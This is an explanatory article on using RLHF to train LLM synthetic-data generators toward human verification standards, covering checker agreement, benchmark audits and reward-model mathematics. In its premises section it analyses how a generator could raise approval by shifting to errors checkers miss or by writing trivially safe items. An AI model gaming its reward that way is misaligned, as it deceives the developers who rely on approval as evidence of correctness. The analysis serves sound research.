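# Using reinforcement learning from human feedback to make LLM data generation match human verification standards

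## The proposal and the argument behind it

Synthetic data is training or test material written by a model rather than written or gathered by people. Large language models (LLMs) now produce a great deal of it. A developer asks one model, the generator, for thousands of examples, called items, such as questions with answers or claims with labels. The developer then trains another model, the downstream model, on the resulting dataset. Some items are wrong, ambiguous or repetitive. One proposed remedy is to train the generator on people's verdicts about its items, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), until most of what it writes would pass a careful human check.

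Developers turn to synthetic data because human text is running short and human labour is expensive. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the shortage first, since models train on trillions of words and the supply of human writing is limited. Generated text also costs less, and it lets the developer control style, difficulty and coverage (how much of the range of real cases the dataset represents). *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) also cites privacy rules and the price of expert annotators.

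The datasets have become too large for people to read in full. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert compares Stanford Alpaca, a 2023 set of 52,000 examples with roughly ten million tokens (words or pieces of words), to OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 set of worked reasoning with roughly ten billion. Someone reading 250 words a minute, forty hours a week, would need about 250 years to finish OpenThoughts 3. Human judgment can therefore shape data on that scale only through some intermediary.

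### How a generator writes a dataset

Suppose a developer wants to train a small fact-checking model. Each training item will contain a passage of evidence, a claim, and a label marking the claim as supported or refuted by the passage. The developer sends the generator a prompt containing the passage, a description of the task, a few sample items, and a request such as "write a claim that this passage refutes". The generator picks each token with some randomness from the likely continuations, so running the same prompt again usually gives a different claim. A script then repeats the process for thousands of passages. Each claim's label comes from the developer's request rather than from an annotator, so it is correct only if the generator followed the prompt.

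Published pipelines look much like this. *DataGen* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) prompts a chat model with a description of the dataset, some examples and optional constraints, such as a maximum length, and requests five items at a time. *S³-R1* (2026), which trains a model to search for documents and answer questions from them, uses one prompt to generate questions that can be answered only from the supplied documents and that require all of them. It then uses a separate prompt to have a model check whether the documents contain the answer.

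Here is an invented passage: "The Osk footbridge opened in 1931. A flood in 1958 carried off its two middle spans. The town replaced them in steel and reopened the bridge in 1961." A generator might return any of these.

| Claim | Label given | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The Osk footbridge reopened within five years of the flood. | Supported | Nothing |
| The bridge was under 25 years old when the flood struck. | Supported | Wrong label: it was at least 26 |
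| The Osk footbridge is a steel bridge. | Supported | Ambiguous claim: the passage mentions steel only for the two middle spans |
| The flood of 1958 killed three people. | Supported | Invented fact: the passage mentions no deaths, so neither label fits |
| It is the case that the reopening of the footbridge of Osk occurred in the year 1961. | Supported | Stilted wording, though the label is right |
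| The Osk footbridge opened in 1931. The footbridge at Osk first opened in 1931. | Supported, twice | Near-duplicates |
| Twenty claims, each giving a wrong year | Refuted, every time | Missing kinds of case: no wrong cause, no wrong place, no false comparison |

A person who reads one item at a time can catch the wrong label, the ambiguity, the invented deaths and the clumsy sentence, but near-duplicates and missing kinds of case appear only when someone looks at many items together. A checker can correctly approve all twenty wrong-year claims, and the downstream model may still learn from the set that refuting a claim means finding a number that differs from the passage.

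Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) define terms for most of this in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*. Validity means that a text is well formed, fidelity that it keeps to the intended meaning and task, and faithfulness that its sources support it. Diversity means that the collection as a whole has breadth without repetition. They also observe that most studies judge a synthetic dataset indirectly, by training a downstream model on it and measuring that model's performance. A developer cannot tell from a low score which of the faults in the table to repair.

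Evidence on real faults comes from generators that developers had only prompted, not trained for the task. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 and two other chat models write new items in the style of four well-known tests, and human reviewers classified the errors. In the imitation of TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, 79% of the errors were factual and the rest were flawed questions. In the imitation of HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the likeliest continuation of a scene, 43% of the errors were questions with more than one right answer. These are shares of the errors, so they don't give the error rate across all items. GPT-4 had the right answer to only 44% of the arithmetic word problems it wrote, though models have become far better at arithmetic since.

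Factual errors are harder to remove. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports a check of 40 answers randomly drawn from a synthetic training set, in which 11 contained a plainly false or fabricated claim. A looser count that included errors such as a wrong accreditation body came to 16. A single LLM judged the answers, and no human checked its verdicts. With only 40 answers, the 95% interval for the stricter error rate is 16% to 43%, so the result suggests a problem but gives only a rough estimate of its size.

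Repetition is at least easy to detect. Huang and colleagues turn each item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compute the distance between every pair, and delete one item from any pair that is too close. This method can't detect a missing kind of case, because there is no item to compare. Their results do hint at such a gap, though. The small model Llama 3 8B scored 45% on the original TruthfulQA and 79.5% on GPT-4's imitation of it. Huang and colleagues conclude that the generated questions were less challenging, meaning that the hard cases were missing.

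### The proposal and its sources

RLHF became widely known as part of the training behind ChatGPT. People judge a limited number of a language model's outputs, either singly or by choosing the better of two. A second model, the reward model, learns from those judgments to predict how a person would judge other outputs. The language model then writes a large number of new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the language model towards outputs that score well, while keeping it fairly close to its starting version, the reference model. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) divides an RLHF system into the model to be aligned, the reward model and the training algorithm.

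To apply the method to the fact-checking data, people would read claims about footbridges and other subjects, each with its passage and label. They would accept or reject each one under a human verification standard, which consists of written criteria and a rule for deciding. A reward model would learn to predict their verdicts, and the generator would train against that model. If this worked, the generator would stop inventing deaths and making subtraction errors.

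Nadăș and colleagues made the suggestion in a parenthesis in their March 2025 survey of how language models write synthetic text and code. In a list of future directions, they describe a person quickly correcting or annotating a generator's output, with the corrections used to improve the data, perhaps through RLHF "applied to data generation policy". (The policy is what reinforcement learning trains, which here is the generator.) They offer no experiment or details.

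The parenthetical proposal has some support, because the same survey describes earlier work that used each half of the idea. Some researchers had paid crowdworkers to rate synthetic question-answer pairs, then trained an automatic filter on the ratings. The filter was in effect a reward model, but they didn't use it to train the generator. Others had trained code-writing models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them when their programs ran correctly. Those generators did learn from judgments of their output, but the judgments came from a computer. The proposal combines the two methods by using human ratings to train the generator through reinforcement learning.

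Few similar proposals exist, and none is quite the same. The closest comes from Zhang and colleagues, who sort the ways of controlling generated text by where the developer intervenes and argue that fundamentally changing what a model writes requires updating the model itself. They count preference training among these updates and write that such methods turn a general model into a "specialized data synthesizer". But the methods they list are general-purpose, and their account doesn't include people judging individual items in a dataset. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that annotators and experts review synthetic output, flag bad patterns and refine the generation procedure over several rounds. It doesn't call for training the model on their feedback, so rewriting the prompt would satisfy the recommendation.

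*SynRL* (Das, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a project on medical data, goes furthest in practice and borrows RLHF's vocabulary, but it leaves out the human verdicts. It uses reinforcement learning to train a generator of artificial patient records (a model for tables, not an LLM) to match what Das and colleagues call human preferences. The user expresses a preference by choosing an outcome of interest, such as death or a particular adverse event, and the reward is then computed. A record scores well if it helps a predictive model forecast that outcome in real patients, and loses points for straying from the real record the generator started from. Das and colleagues say they did not ask people to rank the records because "quality" in a patient record has no clear definition and judging it takes medical knowledge. Both difficulties could also arise with text on specialised subjects.

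So for text generators, the idea appears in this literature as a suggestion for future work or an implication of methods built for other purposes.

### Neighbouring practices

The proposal uses human judgments to produce a dataset. A good deal of writing that mentions synthetic data and RLHF together describes the reverse, using synthetic data to carry out RLHF on a chatbot. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) is a recent example, in which one model writes preference data for helpfulness and summarization, patterned on human-labelled datasets, and another model decides which of two responses is better. *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024) catalogues many such schemes. Some have an LLM rank several responses, and others skip the ranking and assume that the larger model's response is the better one.

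Filtering keeps only the items that pass a check and leaves the generator unchanged. In *ProMQA* (2024), which calls its version "generate-then-verify", an LLM writes question-answer pairs about practical procedures and people approve or reject them. *Know When To Fold 'Em* automates the rejection and abandons a weak problem or a failing solution before the model has finished writing it, which saved up to 78% of the tokens. A filter would remove the claim about three deaths at Osk, but the generator would keep producing invented deaths at the same rate, and the developer would keep paying to generate them.

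The chat models that developers use as generators have already been through RLHF, but that has not finished the job. GPT-4 had been through it when it wrote the arithmetic problems, and only 44% of their answers were correct. The people whose preferences shaped GPT-4 were judging replies to users, not checking whether a label follows from a passage or whether a question has exactly one answer. General RLHF presumably helps most with stilted wording, which is the fault in the table that matters least to correctness.

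### Five premises

The case for the proposal needs all of the following:

1. People can reliably tell good items from bad.
2. A reward model can predict their verdicts on new items.
3. Raising predicted approval raises true correctness.
4. Better items make a better dataset.
5. Training the generator does this better, or more cheaply, than the alternatives.

If these premises hold, a modest number of human verdicts is enough to train a generator whose output needs little checking, and models trained on that output will be better. The premises are examined in turn below. Few people have tried the method directly on text generators, so much of the evidence comes from theory or from ordinary RLHF, where the model being trained answers users.

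There is most reason to doubt human checks when the material is hard. The reviewers in Huang and colleagues' study were four undergraduates and a doctoral student, and all five also took the generated tests. They did slightly better than the best LLM on the imitation of HellaSwag and worse on the other three, by a wide margin on the two that required broad knowledge. Someone who cannot answer a question is likely to struggle to check the answer, though checking is often easier than answering, particularly when the evidence is on the page, as in the footbridge example. How much easier it is must be determined empirically, and will differ between a claim about one paragraph and a claim about contract law.

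Even if the checkers are good, the reward model has to extend their verdicts to subjects they never saw, and it can learn the wrong feature. If people rejected several claims about invented deaths, it might learn to mark down any mention of death, even in claims that the passage fully supports. The problem grows during training because the generator begins to write items unlike those the reward model learned from.

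The step from approval to correctness looks the weakest in theory. True correctness is whether an item is right, as determined by proof, execution or experts with no time limit. Human approval is whether a working checker, who has perhaps a minute, accepts it. The two differ on items like the one about the bridge's age, where the checker must do a subtraction to find the error. The share of wrong items that a checker accepts is the false acceptance rate. Training rewards the generator equally whether it gains approval by making fewer errors or by making errors of the kind that checkers miss. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback in text generation, cites Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, and presents human judgment as a help against it. This is a fair criticism of crude automatic scores, but a reward model's prediction of human judgment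 is also a measure, and RLHF makes it the target.

A generator could also satisfy its checkers by producing only safe, simple statements. "The Osk footbridge opened in 1931" is correct, clear and faithful to the passage, but a dataset of such sentences would teach a fact-checker very little. This is why the argument has a separate premise about datasets. Zhang and colleagues offer some support for it, citing work in which simple correctness checks on synthetic examples mattered as much to the downstream model as adding more examples. Huang and colleagues' results are more mixed. Training small models on 200 generated and checked items per task helped on most of ten tasks, but it made one model, Llama 2 7B, worse on TruthfulQA. Verdicts on single items also don't show whether the items in a dataset repeat one another.

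Even if the other four premises hold, the proposal has to work better than the alternatives, which include filtering, a better prompt, a stronger generator and automatic checks. For arithmetic, automatic checking is a strong alternative. Huang and colleagues had the model write a short program to solve each problem and replaced its original answer wherever the two disagreed. Without any human verdicts, this raised correct answers from 44% to about 90% (their text gives 92%, their table 88%) and the cost per item from at most 3.8 cents to 4 cents. No short program can decide whether a passage supports a claim, so human judgment has more to contribute to the fact-checking data. According to Lambert's account of current practice, synthetic data has taken over where models are more reliable than people, but people remain essential for establishing ground truth and at the edge of what models can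 do. The proposal needs tasks on which people still judge better than the generator writes, and as generators improve, the remaining tasks are ones that people also find hard.

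## What a human verification standard is and how reliable it is

Testing the first premise, that people reliably tell good items from bad, requires specifying which people, what they may look at and how long they have. A human verification standard sets these details. It has five parts: the criteria for a good item, the evidence a checker may consult, the time allowed, the number of checkers, and the rule for combining their verdicts. Changing any of them can turn a pass into a fail.

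For the fact-checking data, a short standard might read:

> Accept an item only if the claim has one reasonable reading, the passage alone makes the label right on that reading, and the sentence is clear English. You may use a calculator but not the web. Take no more than two minutes. Two people check each item separately. If they disagree, a third person decides.

This rules out most of the bad claims about the Osk footbridge, though other items are harder to judge. For example, the claim that the flood killed three people fails even if a newspaper archive confirms it, because checkers are allowed to consult only the passage.

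Suppose the claim "The Osk footbridge is a steel bridge" is labeled "supported", but the passage mentions steel only for the two middle spans. A checker who takes "steel bridge" to mean a bridge with some steel in it accepts, while one who takes it to mean a bridge made entirely of steel rejects. The first criterion is meant to catch ambiguous claims like this, but it works only if the checker thinks of the second reading within two minutes. A third vote settles the decision but leaves the claim ambiguous.

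Suppose the generator also writes a reason for each label. It labels the claim "The bridge was over 25 years old when the flood struck" as "supported" and gives the reason that the bridge opened in 1931 and reopened in 1961, thirty years later. The label is right, since the bridge was at least 26 years old when the flood came in 1958, but the reason uses the reopening date instead of the flood date. The item passes because the standard has no criterion for reasons. Whether it should pass depends on what the developer wants the data for. The mistake doesn't affect a downstream model that learns only from the labels, but a model that learns to write out its reasoning would be trained on the error.

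Items with a right answer and a wrong explanation are common. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-checked a difficult exam for language models, with reviewers judging the question, the answer and the worked explanation separately. Among the mathematics items that did not pass the first round, about 60% of the answers were valid and 66% of the explanations were invalid, so at least a quarter of those items had both a valid answer and an invalid explanation.

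### Correctness and approval

Human approval depends on who is checking, unlike true correctness as settled by proof, execution or untimed experts, so it is best thought of as a probability. If a checker picked at random accepts an item with probability *a*, two checkers and a tie-breaker accept it with probability 3*a*² − 2*a*³. A wrong label that 20% of checkers miss is therefore accepted about 10% of the time. If 80% of checkers miss it, it is accepted about 90% of the time, which is worse than using a single checker.

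A generator that "matches human standards" might therefore be writing items that are correct, or items that checkers accept. Suppose 800 of 1,000 items are correct, and checkers accept 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. They accept 780 items, 60 of them wrong. If the generator still gets 200 items wrong but shifts to errors that checkers miss 90% of the time, they will accept 900. The approval rate rises from 78% to 90%, while correctness stays at 80%. How far training pushes a model toward such errors is an empirical question.

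The standard's last criterion, clear English, differs from the other two because it depends on the checker's preference. If two checkers disagree about whether a sentence is clumsy, both may be accurately reporting how it reads to them. But if they disagree about whether the passage supports a claim that has only one reading, at least one of them is wrong. RLHF usually collects a single verdict that mixes accuracy with preference, so the reward model's training data doesn't show whether a person rejected a claim for its label or for its prose. Collecting a separate verdict on each criterion would help, but it would take more work per item.

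### How often checkers agree

Developers seldom have an answer key for fresh items. The usual test of reliability is to give two people the same items and count how often their verdicts match. This is raw agreement, and it flatters people who accept nearly everything. Two checkers who each accepted 85% of items at random, without reading them, would still agree about three times in four. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

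kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two checkers would agree by chance, given how often each accepts. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Here are two invented batches of 100 items.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 40 | 75 |
| Only checker A accepts | 10 | 10 |
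| Only checker B accepts | 10 | 10 |
| Both reject | 40 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

In the second batch each checker accepts 85 items. By chance both would accept 0.85 × 0.85 of the items, or 72.25%, and both would reject 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%, for a total chance agreement of 74.5%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or 0.22. This low value reflects real disagreement, since both checkers rejected only 5 of the 25 items that at least one of them rejected. A competent generator will mostly produce batches like this one, where raw agreement is high but the checkers disagree about which items are bad.

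*Human or Synthetic?*, which compares human and model-written preference data, reports a small agreement check between two of its researchers. For each of two tasks, both looked at the same 50 pairs of responses and picked the better response in each pair. They agreed 80% of the time on helpfulness (kappa 0.58) and 60% of the time on summarization (kappa 0.21). With only 50 comparisons, the 95% interval for the summarization figure runs from 46% to 72%, which includes the 50% agreement expected from random picks. The two annotators had also helped design the experiment, and hired annotators might do worse. For comparison, the paper cites raw agreement of 63% in the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected in 2022.

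In the same check, two LLM judges agreed on 84% of the helpfulness comparisons, more than the two people did, but their kappa was only 0.44.

These figures all come from ordinary preference data, where people choose between a chatbot's responses rather than check a label against a passage. Agreement on the footbridge claims should be higher, because the passage shows the right answer for most of them, but this is a guess because nobody has measured it.

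### What disagreement does to training

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, each annotator picks it with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Under these assumptions, the 80% agreement on helpfulness implies a *p* of about 0.89, so about 11% of those labels would be wrong. The 60% agreement on summarization implies a *p* of about 0.72, so about 28% of those labels would be wrong.

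Independent errors weaken the training signal without reversing it. If each label is correct with probability *p*, the average margin in favour of the better response shrinks to 2*p* − 1 times its error-free size, and measuring it equally well takes roughly 1/(2*p* − 1)² times as many labels. That is 1.7 times as many for helpfulness and five times as many for summarization. Taking the majority vote of three annotators per comparison raises the share of correct labels from 89% to 96% on helpfulness and from 72% to 81% on summarization.

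Errors that checkers share are much worse, because extra labelling doesn't average them out. If most checkers don't do the subtraction needed to check a claim about the bridge's age, collecting more verdicts only trains the reward model more strongly to score such claims as correct.

*Human or Synthetic?* has a likely example of a biased human standard harming ordinary preference training. One human dataset in that study, Stanford Human Preferences, labels a comment as better if it got a higher Reddit score than an earlier comment on the same post. Reddit users also upvote jokes and whatever happens to be visible, and every label carries that bias. Models trained on this dataset fell below the untrained baseline in all three model families, and restricting the topics and filtering by score didn't close the gap. Models trained on HelpSteer3, whose annotators compared assistant responses under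 explicit guidelines, improved steadily as the data grew. Some of the damage from the Reddit data may instead come from training on forum comments and testing on chatbot answers.

### Errors in tests that people had checked

Agreement between two checkers can't reveal a mistake they both make. Finding one requires someone to recheck the items with more time or expertise, as researchers have done for several public tests of language models. The items in those tests came from people rather than a trained generator, so the audits measure only how reliable the checkers were. Any errors they find still cast doubt on human verification of training data, because the makers of a public exam have more reason to get each item right than a developer who wants thousands of training examples.

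MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, was for years the most widely used exam of this kind. Students helped collect its questions from the web. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-check 100 random questions per subject, 5,700 in all. The experts checked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key gave that option, consulting the original source where they could find it. Gema, Leang and colleagues estimate that 6.5% of MMLU's questions are faulty. In the virology sample, 57% of questions were faulty, and about 30% had the wrong answer in the key. Many faults were copying errors, such as one option split into two, which anyone with the source would catch. Others take more thought to find, such as law questions whose intended answer is right only in the United States but which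 never mention a country.

The experts agreed with each other much more in some subjects than in others. Their kappa for whether a question had any fault was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors, describes the far stricter procedure used for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions with detailed solutions. Only questions that leading LLMs failed went forward to review, about 13,000 in all. Reviewers with graduate degrees then graded questions in their own fields, and each question received one to three reviews. Organisers and expert reviewers approved the final 2,500.

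A weakness of this standard was that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In 2025, researchers at FutureHouse checked 321 of the chemistry and biology questions with a literature-search agent and independent experts. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half, while the rest depended on interpretation. The web article *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) gives lower figures for expert disagreement, 15.4% overall and 18% in biology, chemistry and health.

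The difficulty filter probably made the errors more common. When the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so faulty questions pass the filter easily. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key and the models can solve 80% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones pass the filter, and the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. A developer who selects hard synthetic items by keeping the ones another model gets wrong will have the same problem.

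Zhai and colleagues re-checked the whole exam. Outside experts judged each item, several models attempted it eight times, and a second group of experts decided whether it passed. Only 668 of the 2,500 items passed as released. About half of the rest still had valid answers, and many of the defects in the questions were matters of notation. Two separate teams then proposed repairs to the faulty items, and another 1,143 passed after revision. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because the experts could not agree, lacked the specialist knowledge, or would have had to add an assumption of their own.

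The latest audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 202 text-only physics questions from HLE. Physicists then examined the 98 questions that the model had failed on every attempt. They attributed 86 of these failures to the question or its answer key, 4 to the automatic grading, and 8 to the model. So 43% of the 202 questions were faulty, and possibly more, since nobody audited the ones the model got right. Removing the faulty questions raised the model's score from 47% to 79%.

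Across the audit's six physics tests, the physicists attributed only 19 of 308 apparent failures to the model. Some of the rest show how other parts of a standard go wrong. In PHYBench, the program that compared answers gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had the same number written as √6*P*/18. In another test, a question about a magnetic model left out a convention that changes the energy by a factor of four. The physicists saw the model's answers while they judged, so a persuasive but wrong derivation may have convinced some of them. But a missing convention or an algebra mistake is fairly easy to confirm once it has been pointed out, so I don't expect such persuasion to account for much of the total.

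### When the generator is better than its checkers

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) set a much higher human standard. The team collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics and gave them to several AI agents. Most of the calculations would take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong, but the team went back to the specialists and found subtle mistakes in the specialists' solutions. In each of these cases, Astra's answer was correct under the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50. After the last runs, the team also found that two questions had left a convention open, and they widened the answer key to allow for it.

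Astra was solving problems rather than writing them, but the same people would check the output of a generator of the same ability. Suppose 98% of its items are correct, and checkers give the wrong verdict on 5% of items, correct or not. They will wrongly reject 4.9% of the output and rightly reject 1.9%, so about 72% of the rejected items will be correct. If matching the standard means winning the checkers' approval, the generator has to learn their mistakes. Under the other reading, where matching the standard means being correct, the generator is already right more often than the checkers, and most of their rejections would train it away from correct items.

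A defender of the proposal can reply that a standard can be improved by giving checkers more time, more colleagues and better tools. The specialists in *TheoPhysEval* found their mistakes when they had a reason to look, and Zhai and colleagues repaired over a thousand exam items by adding reviewers and model attempts. This is a good reply wherever a question has a factual answer that the checkers have some way of finding.

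The right remedy depends on the error. More checkers help with slips that most people would catch. For the wrong label that 80% of checkers miss, a developer needs to change what each checker does, for instance by requiring them to write out the subtraction. No remedy gives an ambiguous claim a single right label, though a checker with more time is more likely to notice the ambiguity and reject the claim. A slower standard also costs more. *Human or Synthetic?* puts an ordinary preference label at about $1.30, far less than a day of a physicist's time.

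A developer can reduce some of the expense by using two standards. Checkers apply the quick one to the thousands of items that the reward model needs, and experts apply the slow one to a random sample to show how many wrong items the quick one lets through. This adds little expense for footbridge claims, because a careful reader with the passage can settle nearly all of them in a few minutes. The sample has to include items on which the checker and the generator agree. Chandra and colleagues found the specialists' mistakes because Astra gave different answers, so they would have missed any mistake that both made.

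## How human checks become a training signal

A verdict on one claim about the Osk footbridge does little to improve a dataset unless it changes how often the generator writes claims of that kind, including for passages that nobody has checked. Ordinary RLHF has an established procedure for doing this with replies to users. The evidence below on how that procedure behaves comes from theory and from experiments with other kinds of output.

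### The loop

For the fact-checking data, the procedure would go like this:

1. The developer picks 500 passages and has the generator write four claims for each, all with the same requested label. This starting version of the generator is the reference model.
2. Two people check every item under the standard, and a third settles disagreements. At two minutes a check, the 2,000 items take up to 133 hours, plus the time for ties.
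3. The developer fits a reward model, which takes in a passage, a claim and a label and puts out a number. Items that people accepted should get higher numbers.
4. The generator writes claims for thousands of other passages. The reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely while holding the generator near the reference model.
5. People check a few hundred fresh items from the trained generator under the same standard.
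6. The developer adds the new verdicts to the old ones, refits the reward model and trains the generator again, stopping when fresh items no longer improve.

Step 5 is easy to skip because the reward model's scores nearly always rise during step 4, which looks like progress. But training pushes those scores up directly, so only new human verdicts can show whether people would accept more of the items.

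The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single score. According to Lambert, developers mostly train it for one pass through the human data, since more passes make it overfit. He also reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT followed, used 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. By comparison, 500 passages would be a small start.

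### Choices, verdicts and scores

Step 2 can collect three kinds of feedback. One is a choice between two items from the same passage. If the items are "The Osk footbridge reopened within five years of the flood" and "The flood of 1958 killed three people", both labelled as supported, nearly everyone will pick the first. Choosing is quick, and two checkers can agree on a choice even if one is much stricter than the other. But a choice only ranks the items. If both are wrong, the checker still has to pick one, and training will make that kind of wrong item more likely relative to the other.

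An accept or reject verdict fits a verification standard more directly, since the developer wants to know whether an item belongs in the dataset. The reward model can learn to output the probability *p* that an item passes, and training it doesn't require pairs of items. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is −log *p* for an item that people accepted and −log(1 − *p*) for one they rejected. However, a single rejection doesn't show which criterion the item failed, so the reward model has to infer that from many examples.

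When each criterion is scored separately, the checker answers whether the claim has one reasonable reading, whether the label is right and whether the English is clear. The developer then has to combine the scores. Suppose one item has a 95% chance of passing on reading, 95% on English and 20% on its label, while another has a 70% chance on each. Both average 70%, but if the criteria are independent, the first has an 18% chance of passing all three and the second has a 34% chance. If an item must meet every criterion, the developer needs to multiply the probabilities, because an average lets clear English make up for a wrong label.

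Asking people how much better one item is than the other seems to add little. Lambert reports that Meta used the strength of each preference when it trained the reward model for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit had diminished.

Developers can turn verdicts into preferences by pairing an accepted claim with a rejected one from the same passage. Turning preferences into verdicts is riskier. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this in *KTO* by counting every preferred output as good and every other output as bad, an assumption they call naive. Under that rule, an invented death would count as good whenever reviewers had preferred it to something worse.

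### From choices to rewards

To learn from choices, a reward model needs a rule connecting its scores to what people pick. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons. If two items have rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, then

P(item 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

Suppose the claim about the reopening has a reward of 1.2 and the claim about the bridge's age has 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the reopening claim is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

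Training infers the reward model's scores from people's choices. The loss on each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the item the person picked. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked the reopening claim and 1.31 if they picked the age claim. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all pairs. If 73 of 100 people prefer the reopening claim, the best fit is a score difference of about 1.

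The size of a reward difference therefore reflects how consistently people prefer one item, not how much better it is. If people choose a plain sentence over a clumsy one 95% of the time, the fitted difference is 2.9. If they choose a correct claim over one with a hidden subtraction error only 60% of the time, the difference is 0.4, though the error does far more harm to a fact-checker than clumsy wording does.

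### The objective and its optimum

Once the reward model exists, step 4 has a precise goal. Write π(*y*) for the probability that the generator writes item *y* in response to a given prompt, and π_ref(*y*) for the same probability under the reference model. Training tries to maximise

average reward − β × divergence from the reference model

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) over the items the generator writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the generator writes more items the reference model would rarely write. The developer sets β, and a larger value keeps the generator closer to its starting point.

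This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full. Dividing the objective by β and flipping its sign turns it into a quantity to minimise, the average of

log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) − *r*(*y*)/β

Since *r*/β is the logarithm of exp(*r*/β), the two terms combine into

log( π(*y*) / [π_ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1 over all possible items. Dividing it by its sum, *Z*, makes it one, and adds only a constant to the objective. What remains is the KL divergence between the generator and this new distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the best possible generator is

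π*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

Each item's new probability is its old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the total is 1.

Suppose that 60% of the reference model's items are correct and 40% are wrong, that the reward model scores every correct item 0.5 higher than every wrong one, and that β is 0.25. The factor exp(0.5/0.25), or 7.39, raises the odds of a correct item from 1.5 (60:40) to 1.5 × 7.39 = 11.1, so about 92% of items are correct.

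The optimum is below 100% because the last few points would increase the penalty more than the reward. At 92%, the generator's average reward is 0.159 higher than the reference model's and the penalty is 0.065, for a net gain of 0.094. At 100%, the reward gain would be 0.2 and the penalty 0.128, for a net gain of only 0.072.

A smaller β raises the share of correct items, to 99.6% at β = 0.1, but it also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model mistakenly scores claims without numbers 0.5 higher than claims with numbers, the odds of a claim without numbers rise by the same factor of 7.39 at β = 0.25 and by a factor of 148 at β = 0.1. The 92% figure holds only if the reward model separates correct items from wrong ones perfectly and training reaches the optimum.

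### Items that the generator never writes

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability, so an item with zero probability under that model stays at zero however high its reward. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the difficulty is with very rare items.

One gap in the footbridge data was false comparisons, such as "The bridge was closed for longer than it had been open before the flood", labelled as refuted. Suppose the generator writes a claim like this once in 10,000 items. If these claims earn a reward 0.5 higher than all other items and β is 0.25, the optimal generator still writes them less than once in 1,000 items. Raising them to half of all items would take a reward difference of 2.3. Training also can't reward such a claim until the generator writes one, and a sample of 2,000 items has only an 18% chance of containing any.

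In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a toy task. They trained models to produce one exact film quotation, with an automatic reward only when the whole quotation appeared. A model that started with a 3.5% chance of producing it reached 99.9%. One that started at 0.48% reached only 10%, and one that never produced it in 10,000 tries stayed at zero. These were different models, so their starting chances may not explain the whole contrast, but theory also supports the pattern. According to *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), a response that is no more likely than random text under the starting model may need exponentially many training steps.

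Language models trained with automatic rewards on real tasks also change mostly by favoring options that were already plausible. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examines the points in a text where the trained model's next-token probabilities differed most from the original's. At those points, only about 5% of the trained model's top choices had a probability below 1% in the original model under one training method, and almost none did under another.

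Two remedies look useful for data generation. One is to raise the starting probability before reinforcement learning. Clay and colleagues took the model that never produced the quotation and fine-tuned it on examples of the quotation, which raised its rate to 43%. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 100%. A developer who wants false comparisons could fine-tune on a few hundred written by people, or ask for them in the prompt, which changes what the reference model is likely to write.

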